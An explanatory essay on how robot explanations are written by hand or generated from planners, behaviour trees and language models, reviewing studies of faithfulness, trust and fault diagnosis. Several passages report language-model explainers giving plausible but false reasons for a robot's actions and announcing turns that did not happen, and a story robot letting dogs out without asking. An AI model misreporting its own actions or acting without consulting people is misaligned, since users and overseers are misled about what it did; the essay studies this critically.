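# Hand-written and automatically generated explanations of robot behaviour

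## What a robot's explanation is and who can supply it

A robot's explanation is a statement, usually a sentence or two of ordinary language, that gives a person the reason for something the robot did or is about to do. Researchers call an explanation hand-written, scripted or hand-crafted if a person composes it before the user sees it. A generated explanation is one that a program builds from data about the robot. Researchers who study how people respond to robots still write many explanations by hand, because no general method produces explanations that are both true of the robot and clear to a lay user.

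In an invented example, a delivery robot is carrying a parcel across an office to the receptionist, and a long table is in the way. The robot could pass between the table and the wall in eight seconds, but it goes round the far end, which takes fourteen. Someone is eating lunch at the table. The receptionist asks, "Why did you go that way?"

He is implicitly asking why the robot went that way instead of through the gap. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about everyday explanation, Miller (2017) argues that people ask why-questions with a particular alternative in mind, which comes from what they expected. Had the office robot taken the gap, the receptionist would probably have asked nothing. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, give a domestic example in which a user asks for a cold drink and the robot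 heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. People also ask about failures ("Why did you stop?"), and *Towards Probabilistic Planning of Explanations for Robot Navigation* (2024) treats those questions as a separate kind, since the answer is whatever went wrong.

### Four answers to the receptionist

The engineer who built the robot could tell the receptionist, "It keeps out of narrow gaps, where it might hit a chair." She knows what she designed the robot to do and has some idea of what a receptionist will understand, but she doesn't know what happened on this particular run. If she wrote the explanation last month, the robot will play it even if the real reason this time was that a box blocked the gap. She may also misjudge her audience. Miller warns that the experts who best understand a decision-making model are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user.

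A second answer could come from the robot's planner, if it has one. A planner is a program that searches through possible courses of action before the robot moves. It uses a planning model, which describes the situations the robot can be in, the actions available to it, and the likely results and penalties of each action. Suppose the engineer set a penalty of one point for each second of travel and 100 points for a collision, and the model gives a 10% chance of a collision in the gap and 1% round the far end. The average penalty is then 8 + 0.10 × 100 = 18 points for the gap and 14 + 0.01 × 100 = 15 for the far end, so the planner selects the far end. If the program saves its search, the record contains both totals, and therefore the actual reason for the choice and the alternative it rejected. The record contains nothing about the receptionist, who may not find an explanation in points useful.

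*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) describes almost exactly this robot. The robot can justify a longer path by showing the direct one and stating that the detour takes more time but lowers the chance of collision and intrudes less on private areas. This is a good explanation, and it depends on designers having named those quantities. *Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback* (2020) gives a less informative example, in which a user who asks why the robot moves east is told that the move is "part of the optimal robotic plan to achieve the shortest route". This accurately reflects the planner but adds little to the user's understanding.

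The engineer's planning model is a simple example of a Markov decision process, or MDP, which *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) calls a popular way to represent a robot's mission plans. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward. The reward is a number the designer assigns to what happens (the points above are negative rewards). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is the rule, programmed or learned, that maps the robot's situation to its next action. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. A plan is narrower than a policy because it lists the actions for one trip.

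An MDP assumes that the robot can see the state it is in, but the office robot may not be able to see behind the table. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, covers this case. The robot keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state the world might be in, and its policy maps beliefs to actions. Let *p* be the robot's belief that a chair stands in the gap, and suppose that it would certainly hit a chair there. The expected penalty for going through the gap is now 8 + 100*p*, which exceeds the other route's 15 when *p* is above 7%. If the robot glimpses a chair leg and *p* rises from 5% to 30%, it switches routes, even if the chair turns out to be well clear of the gap. An accurate explanation then has to mention what the robot believed, as in "I could not tell whether the gap was free".

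A robot may also have no planner. Its engineer may instead have used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to steer it. A program computes the reward, and training adjusts the network so that behaviour with a high reward becomes more frequent. The resulting learned policy turns camera images into steering commands, and no stage in between has to list the gap as an option and score it. Sakai and Nagai conclude that such an agent can explain only that an action should maximise its cumulative reward, which is true of everything the robot will ever do. Their conclusion is a little harsh, because they also cite methods that extract more, for instance by dividing the expected reward among its sources. But somebody has to add those methods, and a detour made of hundreds of small steering commands is harder to explain than a single decision.

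The last candidate is a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, with access to the robot's log. Work of this kind is now plentiful, according to *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026). If the log records a person at the table, a route round the far end and a parcel delivered, the model might well produce, "I went round to give the person having lunch some space." This is the most charming of the four answers, but it is false for the robot with the planner, because nothing in that planner's costs refers to people. The log recorded events but not the costs behind them, so the model supplied the sort of reason a considerate person would give.

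Real systems run the same risk. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) built a robot guide dog for blind and visually impaired people. A language model announces the robot's movements in phrases such as "Chair on left, moving right". The model receives the detected objects and the waypoints of the planned path. The waypoints show what the planner decided but not why, so the link between the chair and the turn is an inference, usually a safe one. The system sometimes announced a turn that was not there.

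In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) counted such errors. They staged 20 situations with a home-assistance robot, most of them failures, and varied the task and the user's question to obtain 180 test cases. A single language model given all the relevant logs named the true cause in 73% of its answers and made a false statement in 28%. They also tested a set of specialised explainers, one for each part of the robot's software, with a selector to choose among them. This system named the true cause in 97% of its answers and made a false statement in 7%. Three of the co-authors marked the answers without knowing which system had produced each one. The language model was small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, and a stronger model might narrow the gap.

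### Finding, selecting and wording

An explainer has to find the reason for the action, select what to tell this user, and put it into words. Miller similarly separates identifying the causes of an event, choosing a few of them, and conveying them to somebody else. The planner's record is excellent for finding the reason but useless for putting it into words, and the opposite is true of the language model.

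Selecting causes is the easiest job to overlook. Every event has more causes than anyone wants to hear, and Miller illustrates this with a road death that a physician attributes to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence and a carriage-builder to a faulty brake. The causes of the robot's detour include the collision penalty, the position of the chairs and somebody's decision to buy a long table. Comparing the detour with the receptionist's unspoken alternative, the route through the gap, narrows these down. The collision penalty applies on both routes, so the relevant difference is the chance of hitting a chair. "The gap is quicker, but I was more likely to hit a chair there" tells him the one difference that mattered. To select it, an explainer must estimate what he expected, and Sakai and Nagai make that estimate a separate requirement.

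A method can automate one of these jobs and leave the others to people, so explanations can be more or less automatic. Love and colleagues' system combines several degrees of automation in one robot. Some of its explainers use a template, a fixed sentence with gaps that a program fills with values.

| Explainer | Finding | Selecting | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's stock sentence | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer |
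| Love and colleagues: speech that runs out of time | Program detects the time-out | People, who provided for this one failure | People, in a template |
| Love and colleagues: asking a human for help | Program, from a causal model of the task | Program looks for a change that would have brought success | Template, which a language model makes more natural |
| Young and colleagues: guide robot | Language model infers it from objects and waypoints | Language model, within eight words | Language model |

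Even in the last row, people did part of the selecting in advance. Young and colleagues wrote the model's prompt, a standing instruction to answer in eight words or fewer and to treat detected objects as things to avoid. For their navigation explainer, Love and colleagues discarded log lines they considered repetitive or irrelevant and supplied examples of the failures that logs can reveal.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

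An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the robot's action, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws this distinction for programs that process language and points out that either property can occur without the other. The lunch sentence is plausible without being faithful. For the reverse, suppose the robot runs on a learned policy, and the engineer finds by experiment that it takes the gap whenever she lays a mat over the polished floor beside the wall. "I went round because the floor was shiny" is then faithful but implausible, because the receptionist will think the robot is broken.

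An explanation can be faithful or unfaithful whether a person or a program writes it. An engineer, for example, can write a faithful one by hand after checking the planner's record. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) note in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* that a post-hoc explanation, produced after the robot has decided, need not follow the reasoning that led to the decision.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to lose something of the process it describes, and they call for a graded measure of faithfulness instead of a binary one. One of Love and colleagues' comparison systems, which pooled the output of all the explainers, gave an answer that was only partly faithful. Asked about an errand it had not carried out, the robot correctly replied that it was charging and could not drive, but it also reported a nonexistent fault in its plan.

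Users cannot be expected to notice which half of an explanation is invented. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who already understood the system would not need the explanation. High ratings from study participants show only that the explanations are plausible. A receptionist who believes the lunch sentence will think that the robot makes way for people, and may later stand in its path.

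### Trust, reliance and calibration

Reliance is how users behave towards the robot, such as whether they follow it or override it. Reported trust is what they mark on a questionnaire. The two can differ, as when a receptionist gives the robot four points out of five and then fetches the parcel himself. Neither is good in itself. Designers would like calibrated trust, which is high where the robot is reliable and low where it is not, but a very persuasive explanation can raise trust in both cases.

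In Young and colleagues' study, twelve people, ten of them sighted and wearing eye masks, followed the guide robot along a corridor and filled in a questionnaire after each walk. Satisfaction with the explanations and reported trust in the robot were very strongly correlated (0.95). The study doesn't show which caused which, or whether anyone followed the robot more readily. Both visually impaired participants praised the robot's definite tone, and one remarked that it "wasn't guessing". But the system sometimes announced turns that were not there, and its tone would not have helped a user tell which announcements to doubt.

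### Where the demand came from

Computer scientists first built explanation facilities for expert systems, programs that reasoned with rules elicited from specialists. MYCIN, an early 1970s research prototype for diagnosing blood infections, could display which of its rules had contributed to a diagnosis. This was fairly easy compared with explaining the delivery robot's behaviour, because people had written MYCIN's rules in a form that a specialist could read, and the program only had to retrieve the ones it had used.

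Interest in explanation declined after the expert systems and returned with machine learning. Miller attributes the revival to users who distrusted AI applications or declined to adopt them. Sado and colleagues add government programmes and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which they read as stressing a right to explanation. The new systems also lacked what had made MYCIN's answers possible. Miller remarks in passing that an agent explaining its own decision is certain of the causes. This holds for a planner that saves its search, but a trained network has no such record. Its engineers can print every number in it, but those numbers don't give the receptionist an explanation, so the engineers often write one themselves.

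## Why researchers write robot explanations by hand

For an experimenter studying how explanations affect people, the quickest way to get explanations is to write them. These explanations can be very general. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army post, and indicated, with help from an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Like a robot's user, the students had to decide whether to follow a machine that is sometimes wrong, though the aid was not a robot.

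Students trusted the aid at first, but after watching it make mistakes they distrusted it, even when it was reliable. An explanation of why the aid might err prevented this distrust. Students who received one trusted the aid and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

Suppose a student reads the explanation "The aid sometimes mistakes a bush for a soldier". This is true of an aid that is wrong on one slide in 20 and of one that is wrong on eight, so he can excuse either aid's mistakes. But he can't tell from it which slides contain the misleading bush, so he doesn't learn when to doubt the aid. To calibrate his trust, he needs a remark about the slide in front of him, such as "This corner is too dark to judge". An experimenter who chose the slides can write a remark for each one, but the manufacturer of an aid for field use can't, because nobody knows in advance what scenes the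 aid will be used on.

### When no program could write them

In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) accept that hand-crafted explanations had worked in earlier studies, but argue that hand-crafting does not scale to a robot that weighs uncertain information and conflicting goals. In their simulation, a robot scouts the eight buildings of a foreign town with a chemical sensor, a camera and a microphone, and tells a human teammate whether each building is safe.

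An author who wanted to write in advance everything this robot might report about its sensors would need 64 sentences, because three sensors that each detect danger or detect nothing give 2³ = 8 combinations for each of eight buildings. If each sentence also stated the robot's confidence to the nearest 10%, there would be eleven possible values, and the author would have to write 704 sentences and then another set for the next town.

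The obvious remedy was a program that generated the explanations, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier work on explaining the policy of a POMDP. Before their work, researchers whose robots used such a policy had to write the explanations by hand or do without. Learned policies remained hard to explain automatically for longer. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022) still listed the difficulty of getting understandable explanations from deep neural networks as one reason why there was so little research, and their board-game robot justified its moves with 12 hand-written rules.

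The programs that did exist often produced explanations that were meant for the wrong reader or left out the cause. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, wanted a household robot to explain its failures to people without technical training. Fault-diagnosis software could describe a failure, but in phrases such as "localization mismatch with odometry", which means that the robot's estimate of its position disagrees with the movement it has measured. Other programs produced rationales, which justify an action as a person would but need not reflect how the agent decided. Das and colleagues objected that rationales could not distinguish failures that look alike. A robot that stands in front of a milk carton without picking it up may be unable to see the carton or unable to reach it, and its owner has to respond differently in each case.

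Language models can now word a robot's explanations, but finding the cause of its behaviour is still hard. *REX* (Lee, Praveena and Mutlu, 2024), a study of household robots, lists language models among the tools that can give users richer and more natural explanations, and Young and colleagues' guide robot now composes its announcements on the way. In Love and colleagues' tests, however, a single language model made false statements four times as often as their set of specialised explainers. Researchers whose robots have such a set can no longer claim that a script is the only option, but those with only a log and a small language model still can, at least if the explanations have to be true.

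### Finding out what to say

Das and colleagues had another reason for starting with a script. They did not know what their program should produce. They simulated a one-armed robot on wheels that had to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and combined five objects with six causes of failure to get 30 different failures. They wrote four versions of the explanation. The shortest named only the action that had failed ("Robot could not find the object"). The others added the cause ("because the object is hidden from view"), the last action that had succeeded, or both.

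Seventy people took part, after the researchers had excluded ten who made no mistakes even without an explanation. Each participant diagnosed six failures unaided and then twelve more, with one version of the explanation or with none, and the researchers measured how much each person improved. Explanations that included the cause improved people's diagnoses more than explanations that only named the failed action. Explanations that included the robot's history did better than no explanation, but the reported comparisons do not show that they did better than explanations without it. Das and colleagues nevertheless judged the combination of cause and history the most effective, and they built their program to generate explanations containing both.

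Writing explanations by hand first makes sense because researchers can check whether people can use them before doing the work of automating them. Six causes in four versions come to 24 sentences, which a person can write in an afternoon. But to train and test the program, Das and colleagues ran 72 simulations and attached a sentence to each of 2,100 time steps.

Lee and colleagues used scripts to study robots that cannot carry out a request and do something else instead. In one of their six stories, a user asks the robot to put the groceries on the kitchen counter, but another member of the household is painting the counter and has told the robot to keep off it. The robot puts the groceries on the table. The researchers showed each of 162 online participants one story in four versions. In one version, the robot did nothing and explained nothing. In the other three, it found an alternative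 and stated the type of conflict, the reason for the conflict, or the reasons for both the conflict and the alternative.

People called the explanation helpful in 58% of replies when it named only the type of conflict, 83% when it gave the reason for the conflict, and 93% when it gave both reasons. Trust was also higher when the explanation gave reasons than when it named only the type of conflict. These percentages are a rough guide, because 13.5% of replies called the explanation helpful even in the version that had none. The version in which the robot did nothing cannot show what explanations add, because it also lacked the alternative action.

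The participants' comments were at least as useful as the scores. In another story, the robot was physically unable to walk the dogs, so it opened the back door and let them out. Although the robot explained itself, 65% of participants in that story considered its solution inappropriate. In a second study, Lee and colleagues interviewed 24 people who had met a physical robot in similar stories. Most of those who discussed a safety risk wanted the robot to stop and consult them before it acted. A team that had started by building a generator might have automated a good explanation of why the door was open, when the users wanted the robot to ask before opening it.

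This reason still applies despite better language models, because researchers have to study people to learn what they need to hear about a new task. Language models do make that research easier. A researcher can ask one for thirty drafts, check them, and finalize the text before the first participant arrives. The sentences are then not strictly hand-written, but someone has still approved each one.

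Researchers can also use a hand-written script as a standard for judging automatically generated explanations. Wang and colleagues wanted an automatic method with the same impact as the hand-written explanations of earlier studies. Das and colleagues compared their program's output with their own script and found no significant difference in how well the two helped people. Matching a script means little if the script is poor, and engineers who write for lay users are known to misjudge them. The script used as the standard must therefore have done well with users itself, as Das and colleagues' had.

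### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers also need control over the text in experiments on explanations. To learn whether mentioning the cause of a failure helps, they must compare explanations that mention it with otherwise identical ones that don't. A person can write such pairs easily, whereas a language model asked to leave out the cause may also change the tone, the length or the order of events.

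*Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Robb, Liu and Hastie, 2023) gives a short example of the whole procedure. The researchers, at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, were interested in robots that inspect offshore wind farms, nuclear plants and similar sites while the operator is elsewhere. Earlier research had generally found that people trust robots less at a distance, and a remote operator cannot walk over to see what is wrong.

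The researchers began with a taxonomy of faults, a structured list of the ways such a robot can fail, including a low battery. They adapted Das and colleagues' four versions of an explanation to these faults, with advice from their industrial partner, the energy company TotalEnergies. As a control, they added a sentence that only restated the robot's goal. For the low battery, this was "My goal was to move from Point A to Point B." The version with the failed action stated that the robot could not navigate on its planned path. The version with the cause added that it "had been working hard previously and was low on power". The versions with history started from the robot's departure and described how it had slowed to a stop.

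Next, the researchers made videos of a simulated robot moving around a gas station and displaying the faults. They recruited participants online and randomly assigned each to one of the five kinds of explanation. Participants first completed a questionnaire about their attitudes to robots, so that the researchers could check that the groups did not differ from the start. Each participant then watched seven videos, two of successful missions for practice and five of failures in random order. After each video, they chose from a list what had happened and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read the robot's explanation and answered again. Finally, they completed a seven-item questionnaire on trust.

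Asking people twice is the best feature of the design, because it separates what they learned from the explanations from what they had already seen in the videos. Someone who identified two of the five faults from the videos alone, and four after reading the explanations, would score (4 − 2) / 5 = +0.4 for correctness. If the explanations confused someone, their score could fall below zero. Robb and colleagues calculated the change in confidence the same way.

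They analysed 238 sets of responses. In the table below, a "clear" change or difference is one that was statistically significant compared with the control group.

| What the explanation contained | Correct identification of the fault | Confidence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only (control) | Hardly changed | Hardly changed | Lowest |
| Failed action | No clear difference | Hardly changed | No clear difference |
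| Failed action and cause | Clear improvement | Clear rise | No clear difference |
| Failed action and history | No clear difference | Clear rise | No clear difference |
| Failed action, cause and history | Clear improvement | Clear rise | Highest, clearly above control |

The fourth row is the most worrying. Participants who read what the robot had been doing, but not why it stopped, became more confident in their diagnosis but not more accurate. Their average accuracy fell slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. Robb and colleagues warn that such misplaced confidence could have serious consequences. For example, an operator who is sure of the wrong fault may send out the wrong repair crew.

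The results agree with the finding of Das and colleagues that people need the cause. The effect of history is again less certain. Robb and colleagues conclude that history increases trust if the explanation also includes the cause. The full explanation did score highest, but it clearly outscored only the control and the bare statement of the failed action. The study did not establish a difference in trust between the full explanation and the one that gave the cause without the history.

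The researchers also did not manage to change only one thing at a time. In the low-battery example, the control sentence has 11 words and the full explanation has 45. Length could account for some of the trust, but it cannot alone account for the better diagnoses, because the 32-word explanation with history but no cause did not help, while the 21-word explanation with the cause did. The phrase about working hard also appears only in the versions with the cause. It presents a flat battery as the result of diligence, which may make readers like the robot more. Writing explanations by hand lets the author control such details, but only if she notices them.

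Robb and colleagues wanted to find explanations that produce an appropriate amount of trust, but their trust scores also do not show whether the trust was appropriate. Every participant watched a robot that failed in five missions out of seven, so differences in trust between the five groups cannot reflect differences in how much the robot deserved. As with the students and their camouflaged soldier, a good explanation made people trust a machine more, whether or not they should have. The researchers also suggest that explanations help to rebuild trust after an error, but they measured trust only once, at the end, and so could not observe it falling and recovering.

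### What a generator's mistakes would do to the result

If Robb and colleagues had used a generator, some of its explanations might have been wrong about the fault, and the measured effect would have combined the effects of explanations and errors. Suppose a true explanation raises trust by 1 point and a false one lowers it by 1.5. If 28% of the generator's answers contain false statements, as with Love and colleagues' single language model, the average effect is 0.72 × 1 − 0.28 × 1.5 = 0.3 points. A researcher who saw only this average would conclude that explanations hardly matter, even though the true ones raised trust by 1 point.

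Researchers can reduce this problem by saving every generated explanation, marking it true or false, and analysing the two groups separately. This is feasible, since Love and colleagues marked their test answers by hand. Some of the problem would remain, because a generator is more likely to be wrong when the failure is obscure. Participants who received false explanations would also have seen the more puzzling failures, and either could explain their lower trust.

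Control over what participants read is now a stronger reason to write explanations by hand than the lack of a good generator. Fluent generated text makes errors harder for participants to notice and gives the researcher more statements to check. Fixed sentences still make it easier to interpret a study of how people respond to a particular kind of content. But a study of whether a particular robot's explanations help its users should use the explanations the robot generates, because their errors are part of what those users will get.

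### Cost, delay and robots that exist only in stories

Scripts also take little work to write. Robb and colleagues' design covered five failures in five versions, so it needed at most 25 sentences. This advantage has shrunk, because a ready-made language model needs none of the training data that Das and colleagues had to prepare. Much of the remaining work is checking the text. Somebody has to read a 25-sentence script only once, but a generator that writes a new answer for each participant produces text that needs checking throughout the study.

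Delay matters most when a participant is standing in front of the robot. A stored sentence is available immediately and is the same for everyone. A language model takes time to generate an answer, and if that time varies between questions, some participants may interpret the pause as hesitation. Faster models reduce this problem, and it doesn't arise in studies where people read text beside a video.

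Lee and colleagues describe a more basic obstacle. They say they relied on stories because real situations in which a robot deals with unforeseen conflicts by itself were technically complex and difficult to simulate. Even in their study with a physical robot, participants saw its actions in illustrated stories and then questioned it aloud. Software turned the question into text, looked for certain keywords and triggered a pre-set explanation. No planner had decided to move the groceries, so a generator would have had no decision to explain. A language model could have written a reason, but it would have been invented, like the researchers' own, and less predictable.

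However much language models improve, this reason will hold for as long as researchers want to learn how people would react to robots that nobody has built. A language model could still have improved the conversation by matching a participant's question to a prepared answer even when the question contained none of the expected keywords.

### The author knows the cause

All these studies share a limitation. A researcher who scripts an explanation knows why the robot failed, because she arranged the failure. Of an explainer's three jobs, she has to do only two, selecting what to say and wording it. A robot in use also has to find the cause, and it may not be able to.

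How much this matters depends on the fault. A robot can measure its own battery charge, so it can give low power as an explanation, and Robb and colleagues' result for that sentence should carry over fairly well. The milk carton in Das and colleagues' simulation is harder to explain, because the robot records the same detection error whether the carton is hidden behind something or isn't there at all. Because the researchers had decided where the carton was, they could write in the script that it was hidden from view. The difference matters to the user, who must either move whatever is in the way or fetch another carton.

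A good result from a scripted study therefore shows how much correct explanations would help users. The benefit from a deployed robot's explanations also depends on how often it finds the right cause and how much harm it does when it finds the wrong one. Suppose that users identify 50% of faults without an explanation, 90% with a true one and 10% with a false one. If the robot names the true cause with probability *q*, and otherwise names a false one, users will identify a proportion 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.1 + 0.8*q* of the faults. In a scripted study, *q* = 1 and users identify 90%. With a robot that is right 73% of the time, the rate of Love and colleagues' single language model, they would identify 68%. If *q* were below 0.5, users would identify more faults without the robot's explanations.

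The figures are invented, but the calculation shows that a study with a faithful script measures the benefit of a true explanation and does not measure *q* or the effect of a false one. Robb and colleagues' finding about misplaced confidence is a reason to expect that effect to be bad. If an explanation that omits the cause can make people more confident without making them more accurate, one that asserts the wrong cause could easily do worse.

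The script also makes the robot sound more certain than it would often be. In the kitchen, an accurate explanation might have to be, "I cannot find the milk. It may be hidden, or it may not be here." None of the explanations that Das and colleagues or Robb and colleagues describe for their test conditions expresses this kind of doubt, so their results do not show whether people would find it useful or irritating.

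An experimenter can make up for some of this without giving up the script. She can write the doubtful sentence and test it against the confident one. She can also write false explanations and present them at a fixed rate, ideally copying the mistakes of a real generator. Das and colleagues' program, for example, tended to confuse an object that was too far away with one that was too close to other objects. Wang and colleagues did something similar with the advice of their robot scout, giving one version a faulty camera that sometimes missed armed gunmen. Because the experimenter knows the number and kind of errors, a scripted study can measure how much harm a false explanation does, and a separate test of the robot's software can measure *q*.

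## Filling sentence templates from the robot's decision model

How often a robot finds the right cause depends on how it makes decisions. Finding the cause is easiest when the robot decides with an explicit model, like the delivery robot with its planner, because a program can look up the reason in the model and insert it into a template. People still write the model and the templates, and usually decide what the explanation will mention.

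### One template for each part of the model

Wang and colleagues simulated a robot scout that makes decisions using a POMDP. After scanning a building, the robot calculates how likely the building is to be dangerous, predicts what would happen to its human teammate after each possible recommendation, and makes the recommendation with the highest expected reward. The researchers wrote sentence templates for each of the POMDP's six parts.

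| Part of the POMDP | What the program looks up or calculates | What people write in advance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | The recommendation with the highest expected reward | A sentence for each action | "I think the doctor's office is safe." |
| State | The robot's belief that the building is safe | A sentence with a gap, and a note of which belief fills it | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." |
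| Outcome probabilities | The chance of injury without protective gear | A sentence with a gap | "There is a 33% probability that you will be injured" |
| Observation | The latest sensor reading | A sentence for each possible reading | "My sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." |
| Sensor model | The error rate that the robot assumes for a sensor | A sentence with a gap for each kind of reading | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." |
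| Reward | The expected gain or loss for each goal separately | Two sentences for each goal, one for a gain and one for a loss | "The protective gear will slow you down a little." |

The program calculates the chance of injury by multiplying the probability of each possible state of the building by the chance of injury in that state, then adding up the results. If the robot estimates a 33% chance of danger, and danger always injures an unprotected visitor, the result is 0.33 × 1 + 0.67 × 0 = 33%.

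With templates, six sentences for the sensor readings and one for the confidence replace the 704 complete sentences for one town, as long as the name of the building is also a gap. The same program would work for any other robot that uses a POMDP, but someone would have to write new sentences about its actions, sensors and goals.

### Faithful to the robot, wrong about the world

The percentages in these sentences are only as good as the model they come from. Suppose that one building in five is dangerous, so the robot starts with a belief of 0.2 in danger. According to its model, the camera misses 30% of threats and raises a false alarm in 10% of safe buildings. The camera now detects nothing. The robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule, which compares how often each state of the building would produce this reading:

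P(safe | no detection) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.72 / 0.78 ≈ 92%

The robot therefore reports that it is 92% confident that the building is safe. If the camera is faulty and actually misses 90% of threats, the correct confidence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 80%, the same as the robot's confidence before the reading. The reading makes no difference because the faulty camera detects nothing in 90% of safe buildings and in 90% of dangerous ones.

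The explanation is still faithful, because the robot did use the figure of 92% to decide. But it understates the danger to the teammate in the building, which is one in five rather than one in thirteen. The sensor model template would not correct the error, because the robot would state its assumed miss rate of 30%. To discover the fault, someone has to compare the robot's statements with what is actually in the buildings.

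Other sensors can reduce the robot's overconfidence. Suppose the robot also has a working microphone, which picks up unfriendly talk in 60% of dangerous buildings and 10% of safe ones. If it picks up unfriendly talk in this building, the robot's confidence in "safe" falls from 92% to 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.036) = 67%. That is still too high, since the true figure is 40%, but a teammate who has been hearing percentages in the nineties now has a reason to be careful.

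### The scouting experiment

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill tested whether such explanations help people decide when to follow the robot. They recruited 160 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and analysed data from the 140 whose entries were complete. Each participant went on three simulated missions, each covering eight buildings, with one version of the robot. Putting on or taking off protective gear took about 30 seconds, but anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died in the simulation, and the team had to search the whole town again.

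The reliable robot was always right. The faulty robot had a camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes called a dangerous building safe, and about 17% of its recommendations were wrong. Each robot gave its recommendation alone, with the readings of its three sensors, or with its confidence. Participants rated their trust in the robot's ability and their understanding of its decisions from 1 to 7.

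| Robot and explanation | Trust | Understanding | Recommendations followed (%) | Missions completed (%) | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, none | 4.31 | 3.66 | 74.2 | 52.2 | 71.9 |
| Faulty, sensor readings | 6.07 | 5.71 | 81.5 | 93.7 | 87.0 |
| Faulty, confidence | 6.15 | 5.51 | 84.6 | 97.1 | 91.9 |
| Reliable, none | 6.39 | 5.82 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 93.4 |
| Reliable, sensor readings | 6.57 | 6.27 | 93.0 | 91.7 | 93.0 |
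| Reliable, confidence | 6.18 | 5.53 | 87.8 | 94.7 | 87.8 |

With the faulty robot, both kinds of explanation significantly improved every measure except the share of recommendations that people followed. Statements of confidence raised the share of correct decisions from 71.9% to 91.9%. Always obeying the faulty robot would have been right about 83% of the time, which is better than participants did without explanations but worse than they did with them. With the reliable robot, explanations made no significant difference on any measure.

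Without explanations, people trusted the reliable robot 2.08 points more than the faulty one. The gap shrank to 0.50 points with sensor readings and to 0.03 with statements of confidence. This could be a concern, because the faulty robot was still making mistakes. Students in Dzindolet and colleagues' study had also trusted an unreliable aid more after an explanation. Wang and colleagues argue that their own result is different because the students' explanation came before the task and served as an excuse, whereas the robot's explanations came with each recommendation and could help people judge it. Participants might learn to ignore any recommendation with a confidence below 75%. On this reading, people trusted the faulty robot more because the explanations had made it more useful.

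The participants' behaviour supports this reading. Let *x* be the share of the faulty robot's correct recommendations that people followed, and *y* the share of its wrong ones. If one recommendation in six is wrong, people follow (5/6)*x* + (1/6)*y* of all recommendations. Ignoring a wrong recommendation is a correct decision, so (5/6)*x* + (1/6)(1 − *y*) of their decisions are correct. Solving these equations with the means in the table gives the following estimates.

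| Explanation from the faulty robot | Correct recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 57% |
| Sensor readings | 91% | 34% |
| Confidence | 96% | 28% |

These estimates are rough because a death restarted the mission and the groups may not have encountered errors at exactly the same rate. But they suggest that explanations made people follow the robot more when it was right and less when it was wrong. A questionnaire that collects only one overall judgement of the robot cannot be used to detect this. The high trust could still do harm if people carried it over to a task where the same robot gave no explanations.

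The comparison between having an explanation and having none is weaker than it looks in the table. Wang and colleagues report in their companion paper that they ran the study in two rounds. Participants without explanations were in the first, and those who received readings from all three sensors or statements of confidence were in the second. Incomplete entries came only from people who were offered explanations. Four groups meant to have 25 members each ended up with 18 to 23, and the people who left may have been those who found the explanations tiresome. The differences for the faulty robot are large enough that these problems probably do not explain all of them.

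Participants' understanding was also self-reported. People who heard only a percentage felt that they understood how the robot decided, though the percentage contained no information about that. It helped them decide whether to put on the gear, but they could not have learned from it that the camera needed repair.

One explanation in the first round gave the readings of the chemical sensor and the camera, but not the microphone, and added a remark about whether to wear the gear. With the faulty robot, people who received it made the correct decision 74.0% of the time and completed 43.0% of missions, which was not significantly better than with no explanation. The researchers concluded that people could learn from it that the camera was unreliable, but not what to do when the camera found nothing. After they added the microphone reading and removed the remark about the gear, 87.0% of decisions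 were correct. The program filled its templates correctly both times, but the researchers had to work out which readings to include.

### Reading a behaviour tree

Many robots use a behaviour tree instead of a POMDP. The leaves of the tree are actions and checks, and the nodes above them set the order in which the robot tries them, how often it retries them and what it does if they fail. *Behavior Trees*, a documentation page from the robot navigation project Nav2, gives the example of a soccer robot whose designer can combine reusable pieces such as "kick" and "walk" into many behaviours. Designers name these pieces, so the tree already contains words that a program can use in an explanation.

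Han, Giger and colleagues (2021), in *Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees*, proposed sorting the nodes of a tree into goals, subgoals, steps and actions. The robot can then give a short answer from the upper levels and go further down if the user asks for details. This works well for explaining what the robot is doing, but less well for explaining failures. If a robot cannot pick up a screw, the tree shows which action failed but not whether the screw was missing or out of reach.

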